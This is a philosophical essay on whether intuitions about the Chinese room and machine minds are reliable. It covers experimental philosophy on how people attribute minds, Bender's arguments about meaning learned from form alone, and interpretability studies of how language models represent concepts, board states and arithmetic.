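These studies show which minds people recognise but not why. In 2011, Adam Arico and colleagues proposed an explanation called the AGENCY model. They suggested that a few simple cues lead us to classify something as an agent: eyes, certain kinds of movement, or responses to what happens around it. On their model, we are inclined to think that something has conscious states if, and only if, we have classified it as an agent. An agent in this sense need not be able to plan or to tell right from wrong.

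*The Thought Experiments are Rigged* (Adleberg 2013) describes an experiment in which people saw 120 pairs, each consisting of a thing and a property, and had two seconds to accept or reject each pair. Some of the properties were simple conscious states, such as feeling pain, anger or happiness. People attributed these states to insects in 70 per cent of trials, to plants in 10 per cent, and to vehicles and moving natural objects in 6 per cent each. They took longer to deny that insects had such states than to deny that vehicles or moving natural objects did, as if they had to overcome an inclination to say yes.

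The result fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. Insects are animals, and people may simply believe that animals can feel. So the quick answers don't show that eyes and movement prompted them.

A 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner seems to count against the model because it found that people attribute agency and experience separately. People thought that frogs and fetuses had a good deal of experience but little agency, and that God and robots had more agency than experience. Arico and colleagues replied that the earlier study used "agency" for much more demanding abilities, such as self-control, memory and planning. A frog can have few of these abilities and still count as an agent in their model, because it has eyes and jumps.

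Robots are harder for the model to explain, since a robot may have a camera for an eye and move by itself. Adleberg answers that we feel inclined to see a mind in such a robot, but overrule the inclination because we know that robots are machines. If she met R2-D2 from *Star Wars* in her local coffee shop, its movements and timely beeping would tempt her to treat it as an agent until she remembered that it was a robot. A barista who had never heard of robots would probably think it was conscious.

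### Adleberg's debunking argument

Toni Adleberg wrote this in a master's thesis at Georgia State University. She used the barista's mistake, if it is one, to explain why the Chinese room seems to have no mind. Searle tells us exactly how the man, the rules and the paper produce the room's answers before we can think of the room as something we could talk to. Leibniz did the same with his mill, and Block with the nation of China.

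Her reasoning is a debunking argument, meaning an argument that an intuition carries little weight because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Describing a system as a mechanism affects our intuitions about whether it could be conscious.
2. Whether someone describes a system as a mechanism is irrelevant to whether it is conscious.
3. Therefore, our intuitions about systems described in this way are not a reliable guide to whether those systems are conscious.

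She compares the situation to having a microphone and an infrared detector but only one power supply. While the microphone is on, the detector is off, and we would be foolish to conclude that there is no infrared light. Similarly, if thinking about how parts push one another switches off our ability to notice minds, we shouldn't conclude that there is no mind.

Several experiments suggest that something like this happens. In 2007, Eddy Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran gave people stories that explained the characters' actions in terms of either brain processes or thoughts and plans. People who read the brain-process versions were less likely to say that the characters had free will or were morally responsible. One reader explained that "it wasn't you, it was the chemical reaction that did it".

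Anthony Jack and colleagues looked for the conflict in the brain. They scanned people who were either working out what characters in a story or film were thinking or solving mechanics puzzles, such as where a flare would land if the driver of a moving snowmobile fired it straight up and then braked. Thinking about minds raised activity in one network of brain regions and lowered it below its resting level in another. The mechanics puzzles had the opposite effect.

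Neither experiment tests the argument's first premise directly. The people in Nahmias's study doubted that the characters were free, but they could still have thought the characters had minds. In Jack's study, the puzzles and the stories were about different things, so nobody judged one system under two descriptions. People may also find it hard to think about gears and feelings at the same time but easy to switch between them. For example, a surgeon can spend an hour thinking of a patient's heart as a pump, then ask the patient whether she is in pain.

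### When is a description irrelevant?

A description can't take away a system's mind, which is why Adleberg's second premise looks obviously true, but it can give us relevant information about the system. In the eighteenth century a chess-playing automaton toured Europe and beat most of its opponents. Anyone who learned that a human player was hiding in the cabinet rightly stopped crediting the machinery with skill at chess. Learning that Block's machine looks up every reply in a list should likewise lower our opinion of its intelligence.

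So the debunker needs to show that learning about a mechanism makes a mind seem absent even when the mechanism is of the right kind. We can put this in terms of probability. The fact that a system seems mindless is evidence that it has no mind only if

P(seems mindless | has no mind) > P(seems mindless | has a mind)

The impression that a system is mindless is evidence that it is mindless only if mindless systems are more likely to give us that impression than systems with minds are. If everything seems mindless once we look at its parts, the two probabilities are equal and the impression is not evidence either way.

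Adleberg, like Block, points out that a person seems mindless when we think of them as a collection of nerve cells. People do have minds, so if the Chinese room seems mindless too, we can't conclude much from that impression.

Another of Adleberg's examples doesn't support her argument. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and by chance turns it into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman moves into his house and writes his articles, and Davidson's friends notice nothing. Davidson denied that it has any thoughts. Adleberg suggests that it seems mindless because we first think of it as a collection of particles. But Davidson's reason was that the copy has no past. It can't recognise his friends because it has never met them. This reason is open to dispute, but it applies however we describe Swampman's parts.

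### How much of Searle's argument does this affect?

The debunking argument doesn't undermine the judgement that the operator fails to understand Chinese, because a general reluctance to see minds in machinery can't explain that judgement. Searle describes the operator as a person, and we think of him as an agent throughout. We are quite sure that he is conscious and understands English. We say he doesn't understand Chinese because he has had no way to learn it.

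The argument applies to the judgement that the man, the rules and the paper together understand nothing. But Adleberg's evidence is about consciousness, whereas Searle's claim was about understanding. To connect them, she suggests that the room seems unable to understand because it seems not to be conscious. She notes that Chalmers also thought the issue was fundamentally about consciousness.

This may be true of some readers, but Searle insisted in 1995 that the argument was about semantics, and the experiments on companies and robots suggest that people readily separate belief from feeling. If they treat understanding as they treat belief, their doubts about the room's feelings don't explain their judgment about whether it understands Chinese.

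Adleberg proposed an experiment on the Chinese room but didn't carry it out. Two groups would read the same description of the room. One group would also see pictures of the man inside looking up instructions, while the other would see the room from outside, perhaps in conversation with Chinese speakers. She predicted that the second group would attribute conscious states to the room more often, and would hesitate longer when they declined to. This would be a good test of whether the point of view matters. But her proposed questions were about states such as feeling happy and feeling pain, so the experiment wouldn't tell us whether people think the room understands Chinese unless someone added that question.

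### Is it the parts?

The philosopher David Barnett gave a different explanation in 2008. He started from the intuition, shared by almost everyone, that a pair of people can't itself be conscious. Each person can be, but the two don't make up a third subject of experience. Barnett then asked why a pair can't be conscious.

Barnett concluded that a pair of people seems unable to be conscious because it is made up of other things. According to him, our naive idea of a conscious being is of something simple, without parts. He reached this conclusion by eliminating other explanations. Having too few parts can't be the whole problem, because adding more people doesn't help. The parts' own consciousness isn't the problem either, because a pair of carrots seems no better. Nor is a lack of the right relation or structure, because we can imagine the two people in any relation, or as a structure, without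 starting to think of the pair as conscious. Leibniz had already concluded that minds themselves have no parts.

Searle's objection to the systems reply fits this explanation well. He made the reply sound silly by listing the system's parts, a person and some bits of paper. If Barnett is right, we would find the combination an unlikely subject of experience whether or not it was running a program.

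Adleberg thinks her own account predicts our reactions better. In 1999 Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres showed people groups of shapes that moved around a screen together. Although the groups visibly had parts, people said that they wanted and intended things, and counted each group as one character. But Adleberg admits that people may have seen each group as a single object, and that nobody had shown that the result would hold for a swarm whose members moved relative to one another.

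She also mentions the candlestick in *Beauty and the Beast*. It seems to have a mind when it dances with the feather duster, but not when it sits on the table. It has the same parts in both cases, so simplicity can't explain the difference. Barnett could reply that a thing must seem simple for us to see a mind in it, but that we may also need some further reason, such as its dancing.

If Barnett's explanation is correct, whether it debunks the intuition depends on what we think minds are. A dualist who believes that the soul has no parts may say that we find composite minds implausible because there are none. Searle could not easily use this defence, because he thinks that brains produce understanding, and a brain has more parts than the Chinese room.

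### Is it the words?

Eugen Fischer and Justin Sytsma have studied how the wording of a thought experiment can produce an intuition. Their 2021 experiments concerned philosophical "zombies", which are exact physical copies of people but have no conscious experience. Philosophers have used the apparent possibility of such copies to argue that consciousness isn't physical. But readers also know the mindless, staggering zombies of films. Fischer and Sytsma suspected that readers keep drawing conclusions from the word's familiar meaning even when the story makes clear that it doesn't apply.

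To test this, they described physical copies of people and called the copies either "zombies" or "duplicates". As they had predicted, the choice of word affected whether people thought the copies lacked experience. "Duplicate" may not be perfectly neutral either. According to Reuter, researchers have argued that people don't attribute conscious states to a duplicated hamster.

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on the Chinese room, but one could do so by changing the wording. It sounds odd to say that a room understands, because rooms are things we sit in. Searle also calls the Chinese characters "squiggles" and "squoggles", which is how they look to the operator but not to anyone who can read them. A rival version could describe the same set-up as a correspondent who answers letters in fluent Chinese with the help of a clerk. Readers might well say that the correspondent understands,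 but the word "correspondent" would have led them to say so, because it suggests a person.

An effect of wording on people's intuitions would be easier to call irrelevant than an effect of learning how the room works. The word "squiggle" is only a way of describing the scenario, whereas the rules and the paper are part of it, and strong AI's defenders have to accept them.

### Would experts judge better?

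Most of these experiments were on people with no training in philosophy. Adleberg considers an objection based on Timothy Williamson's view that philosophers are experts at thought experiments, as scientists are at laboratory experiments. If so, what misleads ordinary readers may not mislead philosophers. She replies that she knows of no evidence that philosophers' intuitions about consciousness differ from other people's, and that philosophers have theories to protect, which could make their judgements worse.

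Sytsma and Machery's robot study and some of the pain research that Reuter reviews are evidence that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's. Most philosophers and pain scientists hold that a pain must be felt to exist, and many philosophers have assumed that everyone thinks of pain this way. Reuter and Sytsma described wounded soldiers who feel nothing until the battle is over. About 70 per cent of the people they asked said that such a soldier has a pain during the battle but doesn't feel it. Later studies found that answers like this depend heavily on the context, but they didn't show that everyone thinks a pain must be felt to exist.

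This shows that philosophers can be wrong about what everyone finds obvious, so we should be cautious when Searle says that only an ideologue could disagree with him about the Chinese room. It doesn't show whose judgement is better.

The PhilPapers survey offers some evidence about how steady philosophers' verdicts are. It included two moral cases, in which one can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person or by pushing a man off a bridge. Among philosophers who took a side, 77.5 per cent would divert the trolley when the questions came in one order and 89.2 per cent when they came in the other. So training doesn't protect philosophers from irrelevant influences. The survey's organisers also checked whether answers about the Chinese room changed when a question about which beings are conscious came first, and found no significant effect. The verdict on the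 room therefore seems less sensitive to question order than the verdict on the trolley, though a steady verdict can still be a prejudice.

Expertise usually depends on finding out when one was wrong. Chess players lose games and doctors see which patients recover, but philosophers have never been able to check whether the room understands Chinese. Philosophical training should therefore make people better at understanding Searle's question, but not at detecting minds. An expert is less likely to confuse the operator with the system, or to picture the rules as a list of answers.

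### The other direction

Even if Adleberg is right that knowing the mechanism hides minds from us, looking only at behaviour wouldn't make our intuitions reliable, because we also tend to see minds where there are none. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a two-and-a-half-minute film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Of 34 people who wrote down what happened, 33 described the shapes as characters with aims. The other person described the film in terms of geometry, but near the end she called one of the triangles "he".

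The viewers didn't believe that triangles have minds, and Adleberg claims only that they were inclined to think so. It takes very little to produce this inclination. Conversation is a much stronger cue than movement, because for most of history only people talked to us. In the 1960s, people confided in ELIZA, a program that mainly turned their remarks into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed by how seriously they took it.

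Modern language models provide far more cues that can trigger this inclination. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a survey of 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT. About two thirds thought there was at least some chance that it had experiences, and people who used it more often tended to rate its capacity for experience more highly. Frequent users may have noticed something that others missed, or longer exposure to fluent talk may have strengthened the impression. We can't tell which from the survey, which also measured beliefs about experience rather than understanding.

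We can therefore make a debunking argument against the opposite verdict. Fluent answers incline us to believe that a system understands, and would do so even if it looked them up in Block's list. So the inclination is poor evidence of understanding, for the same reason Adleberg gives against Searle's verdict on the room. If her proposed experiment found that people attribute more of a mind to the room when they see it from outside, we would not know that the outside view was more accurate. Like the barista with R2-D2, people outside would see everything the room does but have no idea what is in it.

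## Have language models changed what the intuition can show?

For about forty years, critics could object that nobody knew how to write the program in the Chinese room. Damper pressed this objection in 2004. Borrowing a term from Sorensen, he accused Searle of "undersupposing", which means describing a thought experiment so sparsely that readers fill in different details and then argue past one another. Searle hadn't explained how the program would store its knowledge of the world, or how it would answer if asked what the question before last had been. Damper thought Searle couldn't, because neither he nor anyone else had any idea how to build a program that could pass the Turing test.

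Searle's program only had to answer questions about stories, whereas people now know how to build programs that converse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) says that language models "talk just like we do", and most of the textbook is about models that also write and run code, browse the web and work with other models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that in 2025 models performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

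So the program Searle imagined is no longer fanciful, though the man running it by hand still is, because he would need thousands of years to produce one piece of a word. But the existence of such programs doesn't answer Searle, who granted from the start that the answers would be as good as a native speaker's. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, had already pointed out that anyone who denies that a computer could pass the test is helping Searle, because strong AI needs such a program at least as much as he does. If anything, working language models have removed the objection that his program is fanciful.

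One important difference is that Searle imagined programmers who became very good at writing rules, whereas nobody writes the rules that a language model follows. Its developers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model is good at predicting the next piece of a text, and they don't know in advance what procedure will result. Lehnert could explain how SAM answered a question by pointing to a table her group had put in the program, but researchers have to investigate a language model to explain its answer.

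### The other minds reply

We can't look into other people's minds, so we judge that they understand Chinese from what they say and do. According to the other minds reply, if a computer converses as well as a person, we should either credit the computer with understanding too or stop crediting other people with it.

Searle gave this reply only a few lines in 1980. He said the problem was what he is attributing to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He argued that he couldn't be attributing just the running of a program and the right output, because both can occur without any mental state. He added that the study of the mind takes for granted that minds exist and can be known, as physics does with physical objects.

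Searle is right to separate the evidence for something from the thing itself. A smoke alarm is good evidence of a fire, but it isn't the fire. The other minds reply could at most show that fluent conversation is good evidence of understanding, which is weaker than strong AI's claim that running the program is enough for understanding. However, Searle relies on the Chinese room when he says that program and output can occur without any mental state. If the room shows only that the operator doesn't understand, his answer to the reply leaves open whether anything else in the room does.

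We also have more evidence about people than their conversation. Harnad says we judge other people's minds by their similarity to us in appearance, performance and experience. A stranger has a brain like mine and learned to talk much as I did. A language model resembles us mainly in performance. It learned to perform that way from text written by people who understood what they were writing, so we would expect it to sound as if it understood whether or not it did.

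Harnad thinks that strong AI, if true, would give us an unusual way round the problem of other minds. Normally I can't find out what it is like to be another system. But if every system that runs a certain program has the same mental states, I can run the program myself and see whether I have them. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". He adds that it works only if understanding is conscious, so that the person running the program could tell whether he had it. It also works only if that person is the one who would understand, which defenders of the virtual mind reply deny.

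The linguist Emily Bender objects to the comparison with people on moral grounds. She calls language models "stochastic parrots" because, in her view, they stitch together linguistic forms without reference to meaning. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender 2025), she quotes a common retort, "how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?", and then discusses what it is to treat people as less than fully human. Asking someone to prove that she has an inner life may well be insulting, but the philosophical problem doesn't require us to doubt that other people have minds. We can be certain that they do and still want to know what justifies our certainty, and whether it would justify the same conclusion about a machine.

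### Is the dispute about anything?

If no conversation, however long, could reveal whether a machine understood, we might wonder what the two sides disagree about. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the well-known replies to Searle dispute who or what in the room understands without defining understanding, so Searle can always say that whatever they have found isn't real understanding. This is a fair warning about the system, but we don't need a definition to see that the operator doesn't understand Chinese.

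A question can matter even if behaviour can't settle it. Someone who is completely paralysed may understand what people say to her without being able to show it, and her family would still want to know whether she does. Doctors might find out by scanning her brain, because they know what such scans look like in people who can report what they have understood. We have no scan for machines that has been checked in this way. Searle's question still makes sense, but we don't know what observation would answer it.

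Much of what people want to know about actual language models is easier to investigate. Any test covers only a sample of cases, and we want to know what the model will do in new ones. Keller and Eisenmann describe an example. In a standard psychological test of false belief, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and assumes it contains chocolate. In 2023 Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent. GPT-3.5, an early model, could pass the original test but often failed to recognise that a person looking at a transparent bag would see the popcorn. Ullman doubted that such models could represent other people's beliefs at all. But in 2025 Pi and colleagues found that many of the errors went away when the story spelled out what transparency implies, so the models had apparently been missing that fact.

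Neither the original test nor the first failure could distinguish these explanations. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports a similar view from O'Connor, who thinks behaviour alone can't settle whether models take part in "language games", Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for the shared activities in which words have their uses. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) makes much the same point about the error rates that developers now use to evaluate models. Like the Turing test, these rates measure the output and don't show whether there is any thought behind it.

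### Looking inside

Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that one can study a language model as a black box, by asking it questions, or examine how it represents language internally. The second approach suits strong AI's defenders because researchers can use it to find out whether a system works out its answers or looks them up, as Block's machine does. It needn't involve the hardware, which these defenders regard as irrelevant.

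Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the calculations inside trained models. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings from this field to argue against the view that language models only match statistical patterns in text. They assume that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding.

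*Conceptual understanding* connects the many ways in which one thing can appear. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, that became strong when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern responded to pictures and to descriptions in several languages, and only that bridge produced its strongest responses. To test whether the model used this pattern, they forced it to ten times its normal maximum. The model usually said it had no physical form when asked about it, but now it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its beautiful orange colour.

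*State-of-the-world understanding* connects such concepts into facts and keeps track of them as they change. The example comes from Othello, where a single move can flip many discs from one colour to the other. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games with an opening they had kept out of its training. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that they could read the state of every square from the model's internal activity almost perfectly, as long as they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When either team altered this internal board, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

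*Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with the rule behind them. Nanda and colleagues trained another small model to add numbers in a system that starts again from 0 after 112, as a clock starts again after 12. In this system 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The model first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new ones right. The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle and to add the angles, using formulas such as

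cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A rotation of 55 steps followed by one of 71 goes once round the circle and ends at 13, so the model never has to subtract 113. It did this on several circles at once, each turning at a different speed, which let it tell the correct answer apart from nearby numbers.

### A committee of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz are cautious about how much this shows. The Othello and addition models are toy models. Othello has 64 squares and complete information, and a model that can track the game may not be able to track the world. Even the Othello model seemed to rely less on its internal board towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts then worked well enough. Researchers still dispute whether one of the main methods for finding patterns like the one for the bridge reveals what a model really uses.

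Large models contain what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text to general procedures, working in parallel. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the answer at roughly 92 while others work out the final digits, and together they produce 95. Researchers also found a mechanism that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but others that respond to whether the premises sound plausible can outweigh it. Beckmann and Queloz compare the model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. People use shortcuts too, but they can override them and look for a few principles that explain many things. A model may therefore contain a mechanism that deserves to be called understanding and still reach a particular answer by a shortcut.

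Levesque argued that Searle's rule book couldn't be a list of complete answers. Researchers have since found that language models contain, alongside memorised text, some procedures for keeping track of things and working things out that nobody wrote by hand. These procedures give defenders of strong AI something definite to point to.

But the findings also help the sceptic. Block's independent reason for crediting a system with mental states was that it matched human psychology, and the motley mix suggests that language models match it only partly.

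### What would the operator notice?

Suppose Searle's operator ran Claude 3 Sonnet by hand. At some stage he would calculate the numbers that make up the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. If he multiplied them by ten, as the researchers did, every reply he produced would tend to bring up the bridge. He wouldn't know why, or even that a bridge was involved. So interpretability research doesn't undermine the judgement that he understands nothing.

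It doesn't extend that judgement to the whole system either. Beckmann and Queloz don't discuss Searle, and they start from an assumption he would reject. If understanding consists in grasping connections, and having the right internal organisation counts as grasping them, then they have good evidence that some models understand some things. Searle would answer that the models have connected symbols with other symbols, which he had already allowed the program in the room to do. The experiments show that the models have a certain internal organisation, but they weren't designed to test whether that organisation is enough for understanding.

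Beckmann and Queloz answer a Searle-like sceptic who says that a pattern may reliably accompany the bridge without being *about* it. They reply that the pattern also causes the model's talk about the bridge and helps explain why that talk is successful. They also cite an argument by Mollo and Millière that training gives such patterns a function, much as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood. Something with a function can go wrong, so on this view the model misapplied its representation of the bridge when it described itself as made of towers and cables.

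This is a better answer to Searle than pointing to fluent conversation. Searle said an onlooker could read the symbols in the room as stock prices. An onlooker could read the Othello model's activity that way too, but that reading wouldn't predict what happens when researchers change one square of the internal board. Searle could still reply that any game with the same structure as Othello would fit the activity equally well, and that having a function isn't the same as meaning something. The argument is then about theories of representation, and neither side can win it by appealing to intuitions about the room.

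### The library in Thailand

Bender argues that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, whatever is going on inside it. In a thought experiment she published with Alexander Koller in 2020, an octopus listens in on messages between two people and learns to imitate them. It can manage small talk about sunsets, but when one of them writes that a bear is chasing her and all she has is a stick, it can't help, because it has never learned what bears and sticks are. Bender illustrated its replies with useless ones from GPT-2, a 2019 model. Current models give sensible advice about bears, so the story no longer works as a prediction of what they will say. This doesn't refute her main claim, because she holds that even when the octopus's messages make sense, the human reader is making sense of them.

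Bender's later thought experiment doesn't depend on bad answers. In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (2023), she asks you to imagine being alone in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and plenty of food. The library has no books that contain pictures or any writing that isn't Thai. Could you learn Thai, and if so, how?

You could look for recurring sequences of characters and guess that they are grammatical words or endings, or search for a book that is obviously a translation of one you know well. Bender argues that only strategies that bring in information from outside the text would work. Recognising a translation, for example, requires already knowing the story. She concludes that language models, which get only the form of language in training, haven't understood what they imitate. Children don't learn language from form alone either. Bender cites evidence that they don't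 learn it just from hearing television or radio, and that they learn words faster when they and an adult are attending to the same thing.

Her judgement about the reader is good, and we can partly check it against past decipherments. Scholars learned to read Egyptian hieroglyphs using the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Greek. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, the script of Bronze Age Greece, without a bilingual text, but he used known place names, and the language turned out to be Greek, which also helped him.

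Bender's library resembles the Chinese room but tests a different claim. Searle's operator has a finished program, and Searle asks whether running it produces understanding. Bender's reader has to learn the language without a program, so her argument is about what training on text alone can teach. It leaves open whether a model with access to the world could learn meaning, whereas Searle says that a camera would only supply more symbols.

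The two arguments also use different premises to draw a conclusion about a machine from a case about a person. Searle relies on strong AI's own claim that whatever runs the program understands. Bender needs the premise that if an intelligent person couldn't learn meaning from text alone, a machine couldn't either. You would arrive at the library already knowing about food, families and weather, while the machine has only the text, so in this respect the premise is generous to the machine. But no reader could notice patterns across as many sentences as a language model trains on, so the premise also puts the machine at a disadvantage.

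Bender gives you unlimited time, however, so with enough paper you could do the machine's work yourself, training a language model on the whole library by hand and then using it to write fluent Thai. You still wouldn't know what you had written. But you would be in the same position as Searle's operator, and a critic could reply that the system you had built might understand Thai even though you don't. The thought experiment shows only what the reader would know, so Bender needs a further argument to show that nothing else in the library could know more.

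The Othello model is a small test of Bender's claim, since it was trained only on moves and never saw a board, yet it built something that works as one. A defender of Bender can say that this was possible because Othello is a purely formal game. The structure of the moves contains everything about the board that matters to play, but there is more to a hamburger than its place in a structure. The transparent bag supports her up to a point, because the models' knowledge had a gap where most people would rely on having seen such bags, though more text was enough to fill it.

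Keller and Eisenmann note that many of the most powerful current models also process images and sound, whereas Bender removed the illustrated books from her library because pictures would have helped you. The models that van Duijn and colleagues describe can also act, observe the results and adjust what they do next. Bender's argument from form alone therefore applies most directly to models trained only on text. She could reply that a child has a companion to share the pictures with and a model does not. If she said instead that pictures are just more numbers to a machine, she would be giving Searle's answer to the robot reply and would need his reasons for it.

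### A defence and a denial from 2026

Keller and Eisenmann think a popular argument against language models rests on misconceptions about optimisation. The argument is that because developers train a model to predict the next piece of text, all it ever does is predict from memorised patterns. But knowing the goal of a training process isn't enough to know what the process will build to reach it. The Othello model was trained only to predict moves, and it ended up tracking the board. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it has produced brains that can do geometry.

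This refutes the popular argument, but it doesn't show that models understand, and Keller and Eisenmann don't say it does. They want a discussion that takes the differences between people and models seriously without ruling out machine cognition in advance. It also doesn't affect Searle's argument, because he never relied on how the program came about.

Bender's denial is more sweeping. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender 2026), she argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply the term to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate or generate text, and grouping them together creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. She also says that researchers have claimed without support to have achieved general "natural language understanding", because they treated a very large dataset or a varied set of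 tests as a substitute for generality.

Bender is right that a high score on a varied set of tests doesn't establish understanding, and Searle would agree. Her complaint about grouping works less well against language models, since a single model can now translate, write programs and solve olympiad problems. But a completely general system might still understand nothing, and a narrow one might understand its small subject. To show that language models don't understand, Bender therefore has to rely on her argument that form can't teach meaning, while defenders who want to show that they do have to assume that the right organisation is enough.
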